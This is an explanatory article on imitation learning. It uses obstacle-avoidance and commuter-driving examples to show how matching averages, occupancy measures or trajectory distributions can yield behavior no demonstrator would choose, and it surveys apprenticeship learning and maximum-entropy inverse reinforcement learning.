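# How imitation learning that matches statistics can produce behavior no demonstrator would choose

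## What does an imitator match, and which behavior would no demonstrator choose?

In imitation learning, engineers train a machine learning system on recordings of people doing a task, instead of writing rules for the task or a score for doing it well. An early success was ALVINN, a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the 1980s to steer a vehicle from camera images. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count it among the best-known results in their survey of the field, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Many robots still learn this way, and language models are first trained to imitate human text. The demonstrator is the person or system whose recorded behavior serves as training data, and the imitator is the system that learns to reproduce that behavior.

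The recordings usually come from many demonstrators, who do the task in different ways. Most training methods adjust the imitator until some statistic of its behavior matches the same statistic of the recordings, rather than copying one demonstrator. This can allow behavior that no demonstrator would have chosen.

The usual example is an obstacle in the road. Half the demonstrators pass it on the left, half on the right, and nobody hits it. An imitator that learns from them may average the two and steer straight into the obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes this crash for a cloned racecar driver. Or the imitator may choose a side again at every moment and swerve between the two. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has to get around a T-shaped block. If it draws each action independently,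 consecutive actions can come from different routes, and the robot jitters between them. Or the imitator may choose a side at random at the start and keep to it. That gets it past the obstacle, but a driver who always goes left never chooses at random.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, measured both the crashing and the swerving. They simulated a walking robot among obstacles and trained it on about 10,000 paths from a planner that saw the whole map, while the robot saw only a three-meter square around itself. They tried four existing methods. The two that predict one action per situation steered smoothly, with at most 0.22 abrupt changes of heading per 100 steps, but collided in 56 to 85 percent of trials. The two that sample from several possible actions changed heading abruptly 1.5 to 3.4 times per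 100 steps and collided about as often. None of the four reached the goal in more than 43 percent of cases with familiar numbers of obstacles, or 20 percent on new maps. A policy that first chose a gap and then steered for it reached the goal in 96.5 and 95.2 percent of cases, respectively. Averaging and switching would explain the pattern, but Peng and colleagues have not proven that these caused each collision, and they allow that a wider view of the map might have helped the sampling methods.

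### States, actions and policies

An episode is one run of the task, here one drive past the obstacle. At each step the car is in some state (its position and speed, and the obstacle's position) and the driver takes an action, such as turning the wheel to a certain angle. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores each step, perhaps minus 100 for a collision and minus 1 for every second on the road. In imitation learning the reward is usually missing, and engineers assume that the demonstrators did well by some standard that nobody wrote down.

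Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product:

$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $I$ is the chance of starting in state $s_0$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the chance of moving to the next state after the action. The policy in this formula is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Human demonstrators, by contrast, tie what they do now to what they did before in order to commit to one side. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* that this makes it hard even to define "the expert's policy". Once the car is well over to the left, its position reveals the driver's plan, but early in the maneuver it may not.

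Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to imitate. It treats the recordings as a set of questions and answers, with the situation as the question and the demonstrator's action as the answer, and it fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. The trouble with averages appears at once if the imitator must answer with a single number. Write left as −1, right as +1 and straight ahead as 0, and let training penalize the squared error. The average penalty for answering $x$ is

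$$\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2 = x^2+1,$$

which is smallest at $x=0$. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, trained an imitator of this kind on four synthetic navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. It followed the invalid average path on all four and never succeeded.

An imitator that answers with probabilities can avoid the average. Training then raises the probability it gives to the actions in the recordings, and with unlimited data, Datres and colleagues note, this amounts to minimizing a KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

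$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and its value can depend heavily on their order. Suppose demonstrators facing an obstacle go left with probability 0.5, go right with probability 0.5, and never go straight ahead. One imitator goes left with probability 0.4, right with probability 0.4, and straight into the obstacle with probability 0.2. The divergence from the demonstrators to this imitator is $\ln(0.5/0.4)$, about 0.22, but the divergence from the imitator to the demonstrators is infinite because the imitator sometimes does what the demonstrators never do. A second imitator always goes left. The divergence from the demonstrators to this imitator is infinite because it never goes right, but the divergence from the imitator to the demonstrators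 is only $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

The forward KL averages over the demonstrators' behavior and penalizes the imitator for missing things they do, while the reverse KL averages over the imitator's behavior and penalizes it for doing things they don't. Under the forward KL, a car that crashes one time in five is a better imitation than a car that always passes safely on the left.

### From averages to whole trajectories

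The designer of an imitation learner must decide, as Osa and colleagues put it, "what should be matched between the expert and the learner." The possible answers range from coarse to fine, and a road with two obstacles shows how they differ. The obstacles are far enough apart for the car to return to the middle between them. Half the demonstrators pass both obstacles on the left, and the other half pass both on the right.

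The coarsest answer is a short list of averages. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had tasks like driving in mind, where it is hard to write down how to trade one aim against another. They treat the demonstrator as someone who pursues an unknown reward, a weighted sum of known features such as collisions or time in a lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the average totals of those features over an episode, usually with a discount that makes later steps count for less:

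$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Gleave and Toyer explain why an imitator might match only feature expectations. If the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, then the expected total reward is $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ earn the same reward on average, whatever the weights $\theta$ are. This guarantee doesn't hold if the demonstrators cared about something that isn't among the features.

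Suppose the features are undiscounted counts of left passes, right passes and collisions on the road with two obstacles. The demonstrators average one left pass, one right pass and no collisions. An imitator that always passes the first obstacle on the left and the second on the right matches those averages exactly, although no demonstrator drove that way.

A finer statistic is the occupancy measure, which records how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the formula:

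$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrators' individual pairs of state and action from the imitator's, while the imitator is trained to make them indistinguishable. The car that always goes left and then right would fail, because half the demonstrators pass the first obstacle on the right. But a car that chooses its side by a new coin toss at each obstacle would match the demonstrators' pairs. It goes left half the time at each obstacle, as the demonstrators do, but unlike them it changes sides in half of its episodes.

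*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) restates a theorem that only one memoryless policy has a given occupancy measure, namely $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. On this road, the only memoryless policy that matches the occupancy measure is therefore the coin-tosser. Drivers who remember which side they chose have the same occupancy measure but behave differently.

The distribution over whole trajectories is finer still. In the demonstrations, left-left and right-right each have probability one half. The coin-tosser produces each of the four combinations with probability one quarter, so it fails to match this distribution.

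| Imitator | Average features | Occupancy measure | Whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right, every time | match | no match | no match |
| A fresh coin at each obstacle | match | match | no match |
| One coin at the start, then the same side twice | match | match | match |

The car in the last row follows a mixture policy, meaning it picks one of several policies at random when the episode begins and follows it to the end.

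An imitator that matches the demonstrators' distribution over whole trajectories also matches their occupancy measure, and one that matches their occupancy measure also matches their average features, provided the features add up step by step. (A feature of the whole episode, such as "changed sides", would distinguish the coin-tosser from the demonstrators.) Ke and colleagues prove a version of this for inexact matching. For a family of divergences that includes KL, the divergence between average state-action distributions is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions. For the coin-tosser, the forward KL is 0 between average state-action distributions and $\ln 2$ between trajectory distributions, so an engineer who measures only the first would see a perfect imitation.

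Engineers have a practical reason to accept the coarser statistics. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, as Ke and colleagues stress, and so does the data needed to estimate how likely each one is. The paths in Peng and colleagues' data run to about 130 steps. With just two options at each step, there would be more than $10^{39}$ possible paths, but the dataset has only 10,000 recordings.

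Block and colleagues prove that an imitator that generates several steps of behavior at a time can, under suitable conditions, come close to the demonstrators' distribution at every time step. Their main guarantee treats each time step separately, a standard the coin-tosser would meet perfectly. They need stronger conditions to cover the joint distribution of actions over an episode.

### What exact matching of trajectories guarantees

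Suppose an imitator matches the distribution over whole trajectories exactly. The recordings come from several demonstrators, and demonstrator $i$ contributes a share $w_i$, so the pooled distribution is $p(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(\tau)$. Any trajectory the imitator can produce has positive probability in the pool, so at least one term of the sum is positive, which means at least one demonstrator could have produced the same trajectory. With continuous states, the argument applies to sets of trajectories. Any set that has probability zero for every demonstrator also has probability zero for the imitator. This rules out both crashing into the obstacle and changing sides between obstacles.

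The guarantee applies to the true distribution, but engineers have only a sample of it. It also requires an imitator that can remember its plan or infer it from the state. Finally, it covers only behavior within a single episode. A driver's habit of going left every day spans many episodes, so the distribution over single episodes does not capture it.

### Three senses of "no demonstrator would choose it"

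In the simplest sense, behavior no demonstrator would choose is an action that none of them would take in a given state. For example, the imitator holds the wheel straight in front of an obstacle where every demonstrator turns it. An observer can tell that something is wrong from the state and the action alone.

An episode that switches between demonstrators' plans is harder to spot. Some demonstrator took each action, such as a left turn at one place or a right turn at another, but nobody made both turns in one drive. A check that compares single actions with the recordings will pass the episode, so an observer has to watch all of it to notice the switch.

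The remaining sense is a random choice between policies that no individual would make. Suppose one driver is cautious and never overtakes, while another is hurried and always does. An imitator of both may pick one at random before every trip and then drive exactly like that driver. Each trip then has a precedent, but the random choice between drivers does not, and it shows only over many trips to someone who knows which driver made which recordings. If the recordings carry no names, two drivers with opposite habits can leave the same data as one driver who is indifferent between them. Ke and colleagues' racecar driver is indifferent in this way, sometimes steering left and sometimes right, so choosing at random imitates that driver faithfully.

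Unusual behavior need not be worse in any of these senses. Changing sides between the two obstacles is harmless when there is room to return to the middle, although doing so in front of an obstacle can wreck the car. Datres and colleagues observe that averaging also succeeds whenever the in-between action happens to be valid, though they call this luck rather than faithful imitation. Peng and colleagues found a small advantage in copying the demonstrators less. One variant of their policy learned its steering only from directions computed from the obstacles, not from the demonstrated actions. It succeeded in about 98 percent of cases and almost never collided, slightly better than the version that also learned from those actions, but its paths were 7 to 9 percent longer.

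Several causes lead an imitator into such behavior, and they call for different remedies:

- The statistic can be too coarse to separate what the demonstrators did from what they never did.
- The imitator can have no memory, so that it cannot keep to a plan that the current state does not reveal.
- It can lack the ability to match the demonstrators, for instance because its policy can express only one bell curve of actions where they have two.
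- It can lack information that the demonstrators had, as Peng and colleagues' robot lacked the rest of the map.
- Developers can take a finished imitator and optimize it further for a reward, with only a penalty for straying from the imitative model to hold it near what people do.

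## Why can matching average features lead to a random choice between policies?

Apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, matches only feature expectations, the coarsest of these statistics. Suppose a commuter drives to work in the same slightly hurried way every day. Compared with careful driving, this saves 5 minutes per trip and causes 2 near misses. Reckless driving would save 10 minutes and cause 4.

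| Way of driving | Minutes saved per trip | Near misses per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 |
| The commuter's | 5 | 2 |
| Reckless | 10 | 4 |

An imitator that learns from this commuter by Abbeel and Ng's method can choose at random each morning, with equal probability, between driving carefully and driving recklessly. Its average features match the commuter's exactly, but it never drives the way the commuter does.

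### How the algorithm arrives at a coin toss

Write the demonstrator's unknown reward as $R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, with features $\phi$ and weights $w^*$. The algorithm averages the features over the recordings to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations $\mu_E$, here $(5,2)$, and makes no further use of the recordings. It also needs a model or simulator of the road in which to plan. (Their totals are discounted, but the example leaves the discount out.)

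In the simpler of their two versions, the projection method, the algorithm keeps track of the averages $\bar\mu$ that it can already produce. Let it start with careful driving, so that $\bar\mu=(0,0)$. It then guesses a reward by subtracting what it has from what it wants:

$$w=\mu_E-\bar\mu=(5,2)$$

The guessed reward function gives points for whatever the imitator does less often than the commuter it is copying. An imitator that drives carefully has fewer near misses than the commuter, so the guessed function gives 2 points for each near miss.

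In the planning step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most under the guessed reward. Careful driving earns 0, the commuter's driving earns $5\cdot5+2\cdot2=29$, and reckless driving earns 58, so the algorithm returns reckless driving, with averages $\mu=(10,4)$.

The algorithm then draws a line from its old averages to the new ones and moves to the point on it that lies closest to the demonstrator's averages:

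$$\bar\mu\leftarrow\bar\mu+\alpha(\mu-\bar\mu),\qquad \alpha=\frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu-\bar\mu)}$$

Here $\alpha=58/116=1/2$, which puts $\bar\mu$ at $(5,2)$. The algorithm stops once the distance $\|\mu_E-\bar\mu\|_2$ is at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and otherwise estimates a new reward. Here the distance is zero after one round. The step size $\alpha$ becomes the probability of driving recklessly. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) updates the policy probabilities in every round, whereas Abbeel and Ng calculate them at the end.

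Abbeel and Ng's other version estimates the reward as the one under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. On this example, it goes through the same steps and ends with the same random choice between policies.

The guarantee follows in one line. If the true weights have length at most 1, then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

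so the imitator's expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, whatever the weights are. The algorithm never has to find them, and Abbeel and Ng point out that it may not. In the example it guessed a reward that pays for near misses, which the commuter presumably dislikes.

They also bound the number of recordings needed to estimate $\mu_E$. For 15 features, 95 percent confidence and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, their formula gives a worst case of about 19,000. But in their tests on a 128-by-128 grid, the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few recordings, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed. Matching a short list of averages takes little data, which is a large part of its appeal.

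### Why the planner returns extreme policies

The planner did not return the commuter's own policy, and no choice of weights would have given that policy alone the highest score. The commuter's averages lie halfway between those of the careful and reckless policies, so under any linear reward the commuter's score is also halfway between theirs. If one extreme scores higher than the other, it also scores higher than the commuter. The commuter can tie for the highest score only when all three policies score the same. This happens with 2 points per minute saved and minus 5 per near miss, where each policy scores 0.

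The same geometry holds in general. A planner usually picks one best action in each state, so it returns a deterministic policy. Zahavy and colleagues treat the feature expectations of all deterministic policies as points in space. These points and everything between them form a solid with flat faces and corners, and a linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner. Listing the corners is impractical, since 20 states with 5 actions each allow about 95 trillion deterministic policies. The projection method doesn't need the list. Zahavy and colleagues show that it is a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm of 1956, which approaches a point inside such a solid by stepping toward one corner after another.

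To produce averages that lie between corners, Abbeel and Ng use a mixture policy. It follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, and its feature expectations are

$$\lambda\,\mu(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(\pi_2)$$

because an expected value over a coin toss is the weighted average of the two outcomes.

A long run of the algorithm may visit dozens of policies, but the final mixture never needs more than $k+1$ of them when there are $k$ features. This is Carathéodory's theorem, and the argument is short. Suppose the mixture uses $k+2$ policies with positive weights $\lambda_i$. Look for numbers $c_i$, not all zero, with

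$$\sum_i c_i=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i c_i\,\mu(\pi_i)=0.$$

These are $k+1$ linear equations in $k+2$ unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. Subtracting the same multiple of $c_i$ from every $\lambda_i$ changes neither the sum of the weights nor the average features. If we increase the multiple until a weight first reaches zero, that weight's policy drops out. We can repeat this until $k+1$ policies remain. With two features, we need at most three policies. The commuter's averages need only two because all the points lie on one line.

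If the demonstrator's policy is the single best one for some linear reward, its averages form a corner of the set of achievable averages, and no mixture of other policies can match them exactly. Mixtures become a problem when the averages fall between corners. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observe in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching then requires a mixture whenever the demonstrated behavior is suboptimal. Pooling several demonstrators has the same effect, since the average of different corners is not a corner. Even with one consistent, optimal demonstrator, the estimated averages can miss the corner if there are too few recordings.

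### Is anything lost?

A defender of the method can reply that, if the reward is linear in the features, an imitator that tosses a coin still earns the same average reward as the commuter. That argument is still standard. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents matching feature expectations as a substitute for finding the true reward.

At least one policy in the mixture does as well as the demonstrator, because an average can't exceed its largest value. Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest that, instead of choosing at random, a person could look through the policies and pick an acceptable one. By Carathéodory's theorem, this person needs to examine at most $k+1$ policies, where $k$ is the number of features.

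But which component is good depends on weights that nobody knows. If a near miss is as bad as losing 1 minute, reckless driving scores 6, the commuter 3 and careful driving 0. If it is as bad as losing 4 minutes, the scores are minus 6, minus 3 and 0, and careful driving is best. Whoever inspects the policies must decide how bad a near miss is, and the commuter's own way of driving isn't on the list.

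The more serious loss appears when harm is not linear in the features. The commuter has 2 near misses on every trip, while the imitator has none on half its trips and 4 on the other half. Suppose that near misses get worse as they pile up, so that a trip is worth the minutes saved minus the square of the number of near misses:

| Policy | Value per trip |
|---|---|
| Careful | 0 |
| The commuter's | $5-2^2=1$ |
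| Reckless | $10-4^2=-6$ |
| Fair coin between careful and reckless | $\tfrac12(0-6)=-3$ |

Under this reward, the commuter's driving is better than either component, and the coin is worse than always driving carefully. The reward also explains why someone would drive the way the commuter does every day. Under a linear reward, the commuter would at best be indifferent between driving that way and following either component.

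The designer can fix this by adding the square of the number of near misses as a feature. The three policies then have averages $(0,0,0)$, $(5,2,4)$ and $(10,4,16)$, which no longer lie on a line. Starting from careful driving, the projection method again finds reckless driving first. It then gives the squared feature a negative weight, the planner returns the commuter's policy, and the projection assigns that policy all the probability. Because the feature has to add up step by step, the state must record how many near misses have already happened, so that the first adds 1, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7.

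Abbeel and Ng allow for rewards that are not quite linear. The loss in performance is proportional to the linear formula's largest error in any state. This helps when the part of the reward that the formula misses is small, but in the commuter's case that part determines which policy is best.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, make the broader objection that methods of this kind reproduce a demonstrator's average performance but ignore the demonstrator's attitude to risk. A gambler may earn the same on average as a careful investor without being a good imitation of one. Lazzati and Metelli propose matching the whole distribution of total reward. They measure the mismatch by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 2 between the commuter's near misses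 and the coin's, since every trip is off by 2.

The paper also proves that in one three-step task, with total rewards between 0 and 3, every memoryless policy misses the demonstrator's distribution by at least 0.5, but that an exact match always exists if the policy can also depend on the reward collected so far. The drawback is that the paper's main algorithms require the demonstrator's reward, which apprenticeship learning was meant to do without.

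An average over many trials may not describe any one of them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares policies that are optimal over infinitely many trials with policies optimized for a single trial. One test is a 12-step imitation task in which the demonstrator divides its time between two places, one third to two thirds. Optimizing for the infinite average can give worse results in a single trial. For example, an imitator could match the demonstrator's average by spending a third of its trials entirely in one place and the rest entirely in the other, but no single trial would match the demonstrator's split.

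### Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a highway simulator. The car moved at 25 meters per second, faster than all the traffic around it, and could steer into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately terrible, for 2 minutes each. For each style, the authors ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

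The figures below compare the demonstration with the chosen policy. They are shares of the time, in percent.

| Style | Collisions: demonstrated / learned | Middle lane: demonstrated / learned | Right lane: demonstrated / learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 |
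| Right lane, swerve off-road to avoid cars | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 |
| Off-road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the method reproduced every style. The match is close for most styles, although the imitator of the driver who hits cars spent far less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator had. These results are evidence that the algorithm's list usually contains a recognizable copy of a driver with strong preferences. They don't test the mixture, because Abbeel and Ng chose a single policy to drive in each style. The demonstrators also never aimed for the kind of middle ground that causes trouble for the commuter's imitator.

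The method needs little information about a demonstrator's motives. The driver in one demonstration merely ignored other cars, but the policy chosen to imitate that driver came from a reward with a slightly positive weight on collisions.

### Can a different algorithm avoid the coin?

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), saw a different weakness in matching. An imitator that matches the demonstrator's averages does almost as well as the demonstrator, but also, in their words, "almost as badly." They turned the problem into a game in which the imitator chooses a mixture policy $\psi$ and an opponent chooses the weights of the reward to make the imitator look as bad as possible:

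$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\,[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\,]$$

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know which features are good and which are bad. In each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the features on which the latest policy did poorly, and a planner finds the best policy for the new weights. The algorithm outputs an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The value $v^*$ can't be negative, and when it is positive, the imitator beats the demonstrator under every permitted reward.

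In a driving simulator, a bad demonstrator drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection method copied the demonstrator's speed, collision rate and off-road rate. The game version drove at medium speed and never hit a car or left the road.

The commuter is a harder case, since neither alternative is better on both counts. The value of the game is 0, and the fair coin achieves it. Suppose a detour saves 8 minutes with 1 near miss, which beats the commuter on both counts. The game version would use it, but if a minute and a near miss count equally, the best strategy still randomizes. It takes the detour on 7 trips out of 9 and drives carefully on the other 2, which beats the commuter by 11/9 on each feature. Always taking the detour would guarantee an advantage of only 1, because it is 1 near miss better.

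*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) finds a single policy, rather than a random choice between several, by treating the occupancy measure as the unknown. Its entries $x_{sa}$ must make the flow out of each state equal the flow in. A linear program finds the entries that do best relative to the demonstrator on the worst feature, and these determine a memoryless policy. In a grid world of 48 by 48 cells with 2,304 features, this took 11 seconds, compared with 1,128 for the fastest version of the game algorithm. The method did less well in a driving simulator when the demonstrator was far from optimal.

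A single policy can still make random choices. Syed and colleagues prove that any mixture policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected reward, which may randomize in each state. Suppose the near misses happen at four narrow gaps in traffic, taking each gap saves 2.5 minutes, and the state shows only which gap the car has reached. Careful driving takes none of the gaps, reckless driving takes all four, and the commuter takes the first two. The mixture that tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose between careful and reckless driving takes each gap on half its trips, so its memoryless counterpart tosses a new coin at every gap.

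The averages are the same as before, but the near misses are spread differently across trips. Four near misses now happen on one trip in 16 instead of one in two, and three trips in eight have exactly two, as the commuter's do. If the harm from near misses is proportional to the square of their number, the average trip is worth 0, compared with minus 3 for the single coin and 1 for the commuter. All three policies would earn the same on average under any linear reward.

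An imitator can also match averages by using memory. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) describes a policy that carries a target of features still to collect and updates it after every step. If the target is 5 minutes and 2 near misses at the first gap, the policy can take that gap and continue with a target of 2.5 minutes and 1 near miss. After the next gap nothing is left to collect, so it skips the rest, as the commuter does. But the method doesn't favor this behavior, because it allows any split of the target that keeps the average right, including one that tosses a coin.

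Maximum-margin planning gives up on matching averages. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for weights under which the demonstrated plan $y_i$ beats every other plan, and by a wider margin the more that plan differs from it:

$$w\cdot f(y_i)+\zeta_i\ \ge\ \max_y\,[\,w\cdot f(y)+L(y)\,]$$

Here $f(y)$ holds the total features of a plan, $L(y)$ measures how far it departs from the demonstration, and $\zeta_i$ is a violation of the margin, which the method penalizes. The robot then follows the plan that scores best under the learned weights, without choosing at random. Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on satellite images with a single demonstrated path, once along a road and once hidden among trees, and it planned the corresponding kind of route in a part of the map it hadn't seen. A classifier they trained to predict the next step directly was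 right 70 to 85 percent of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly.

This approach also fails for the commuter, but in a different way. No linear weights make a point halfway between two others score higher than both, so every choice of weights violates the margin. If $L$ is 1 for both alternatives, the smallest possible violation is 1, which occurs when all three ways of driving score the same. Since the method also penalizes large weights, it sets them all to zero, which gives the planner no basis for choosing among the three. If the features include squared near misses, suitable weights exist and the commuter's policy can score higher than both alternatives.

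### Maximum entropy removes the ambiguity

Many distributions over trips match the commuter's averages. The imitator can drive like the commuter with any probability $q$ and split the remaining probability equally between careful and reckless driving. Setting $q=0$ gives the fair coin, and setting $q=1$ gives faithful imitation.

Ziebart and colleagues choose among such distributions by the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and the principle selects the most uncertain one that fits the data, so as not to add preferences for which there is no evidence. For trajectories $\tau$ with total features $f_\tau$ and demonstrated averages $\tilde f$, the problem is

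$$\max_P\;-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau P(\tau)f_\tau=\tilde f,\quad\sum_\tau P(\tau)=1.$$

Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the matched features and $\eta$ to the sum of the probabilities. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln P(\tau)-1+\theta\cdot f_\tau+\eta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)},$$

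where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers play the part of reward weights. Trips with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability of a trip grows exponentially with its reward. Fitting $\theta$ is the same as making the recordings as probable as possible under this formula.

For the commuter, let $u=5\theta_1+2\theta_2$. The probabilities of careful, commuter-like and reckless trips are then in the ratio $1:e^u:e^{2u}$, and their average is $(5,2)$ only if $u=0$, so each trip gets probability 1/3. This removes the ambiguity, and the commuter's own way of driving is now among the possibilities. But one trip in three still has 4 near misses, even though the commuter drove the same way every time.

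Whether this is a fault depends on how the distribution is used. Gleave and Toyer justify it as a forecast. Suppose an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the averages, and the forecaster loses more when the forecast gave less probability to what happens. The maximum entropy forecast then has the smallest worst-case loss. In the example, it loses $\ln 3$ whatever the commuter does, whereas a forecast that rules out commuter-like trips suffers an infinite loss if one occurs. This is a good reason to predict each kind of trip with probability one third, but not a reason to drive recklessly one day in three.

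Gleave and Toyer also explain why the randomness is useful for learning from people. In the model, a demonstrator seeks reward but makes random mistakes, so the model can still be fitted to an imperfect recording. An imitator that samples its actions from the fitted model will make such mistakes too.

Ziebart and colleagues built their model to predict routes. They used location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and a road network of over 300,000 segments. The 22 features counted miles on each kind of road and turns of each type. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips, then compared each model's route with the one the driver took on 7,403 other trips.

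| Model | Share of distance that matched | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Random choice at each junction, weighted by future reward | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvements are modest but statistically significant. For this comparison, Ziebart and colleagues took the single most likely route under their model, so the randomness that helped them fit the data did not affect their prediction. An engineer can do the same with a robot if one trajectory is more likely than the others, but the commuter's three trips are equally likely.

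The last two rows differ because the random choice happens at different points. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that chooses at each junction gives the separate route probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, only because of how the roads branch. The maximum entropy model gives each route 1/3.

The 2008 version has its own flaw when actions have uncertain results. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and a loss of 100 otherwise, while a longer road reaches the reward safely. The model works as if the driver could choose the lucky outcome for a small penalty, so it may predict that the driver will take the shortcut. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the uncertainty in the driver's choices, not the uncertainty in the world.

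### When a random choice is right

Against an opponent who learns from past behavior, a fixed choice can be a weakness. A soccer player who always sends penalty kicks to the left will soon face goalkeepers who always dive that way, so an imitator of a good penalty taker should vary its kicks unpredictably. The coin in Syed and Schapire's game has a similar purpose, but the opponent there is imaginary and represents ignorance of the reward. Driving carefully every day could fall short by 5 if only minutes mattered, and driving recklessly every day could fall short by 2 if only near misses did. Choosing between them with a fair coin does not fall short in either case, on average. But if the commuter's true weights favor caution, half of the trips are worse than the commuter's.

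Randomness is also harmless when the demonstrator is indifferent. If a near miss is exactly as bad as losing 2.5 minutes, every trip in the example has the same value, so choosing by coin flip leaves the commuter no worse off. The same is true for the racecar driver who passes the obstacle on either side, as long as the imitator sticks with the side it picks.

Finally, some demonstrators do choose at random. Suppose a second commuter drives carefully on half of all days and recklessly on the other half, with no pattern. The fair coin imitates this commuter perfectly, while an imitator with 2 near misses on every trip would not. Both commuters have the same average features, 5 minutes and 2 near misses, so a method that uses only those averages cannot distinguish between them.

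## Does matching how often each action is taken in each state solve the problem?

The commuter's imitator went wrong because its designer counted near misses but not their squares. Matching the whole occupancy measure spares the designer that choice. If the reward adds up step by step, then for any reward function $r$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

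so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same on average under every such reward, including rewards that nobody thought of. This amounts to matching features with a separate feature for each pair of state and action.

Matching the occupancy measure, which is how often each action is taken in each state, works for the commuter, who takes the first two gaps in traffic and skips the other two. An imitator that matches these frequencies for each gap must do the same. In general, this method recovers the policy of any single demonstrator whose actions depend only on the current state. It can fail when a demonstrator's actions also depend on what happened earlier, or when there are several demonstrators.

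### The policy that matches a group

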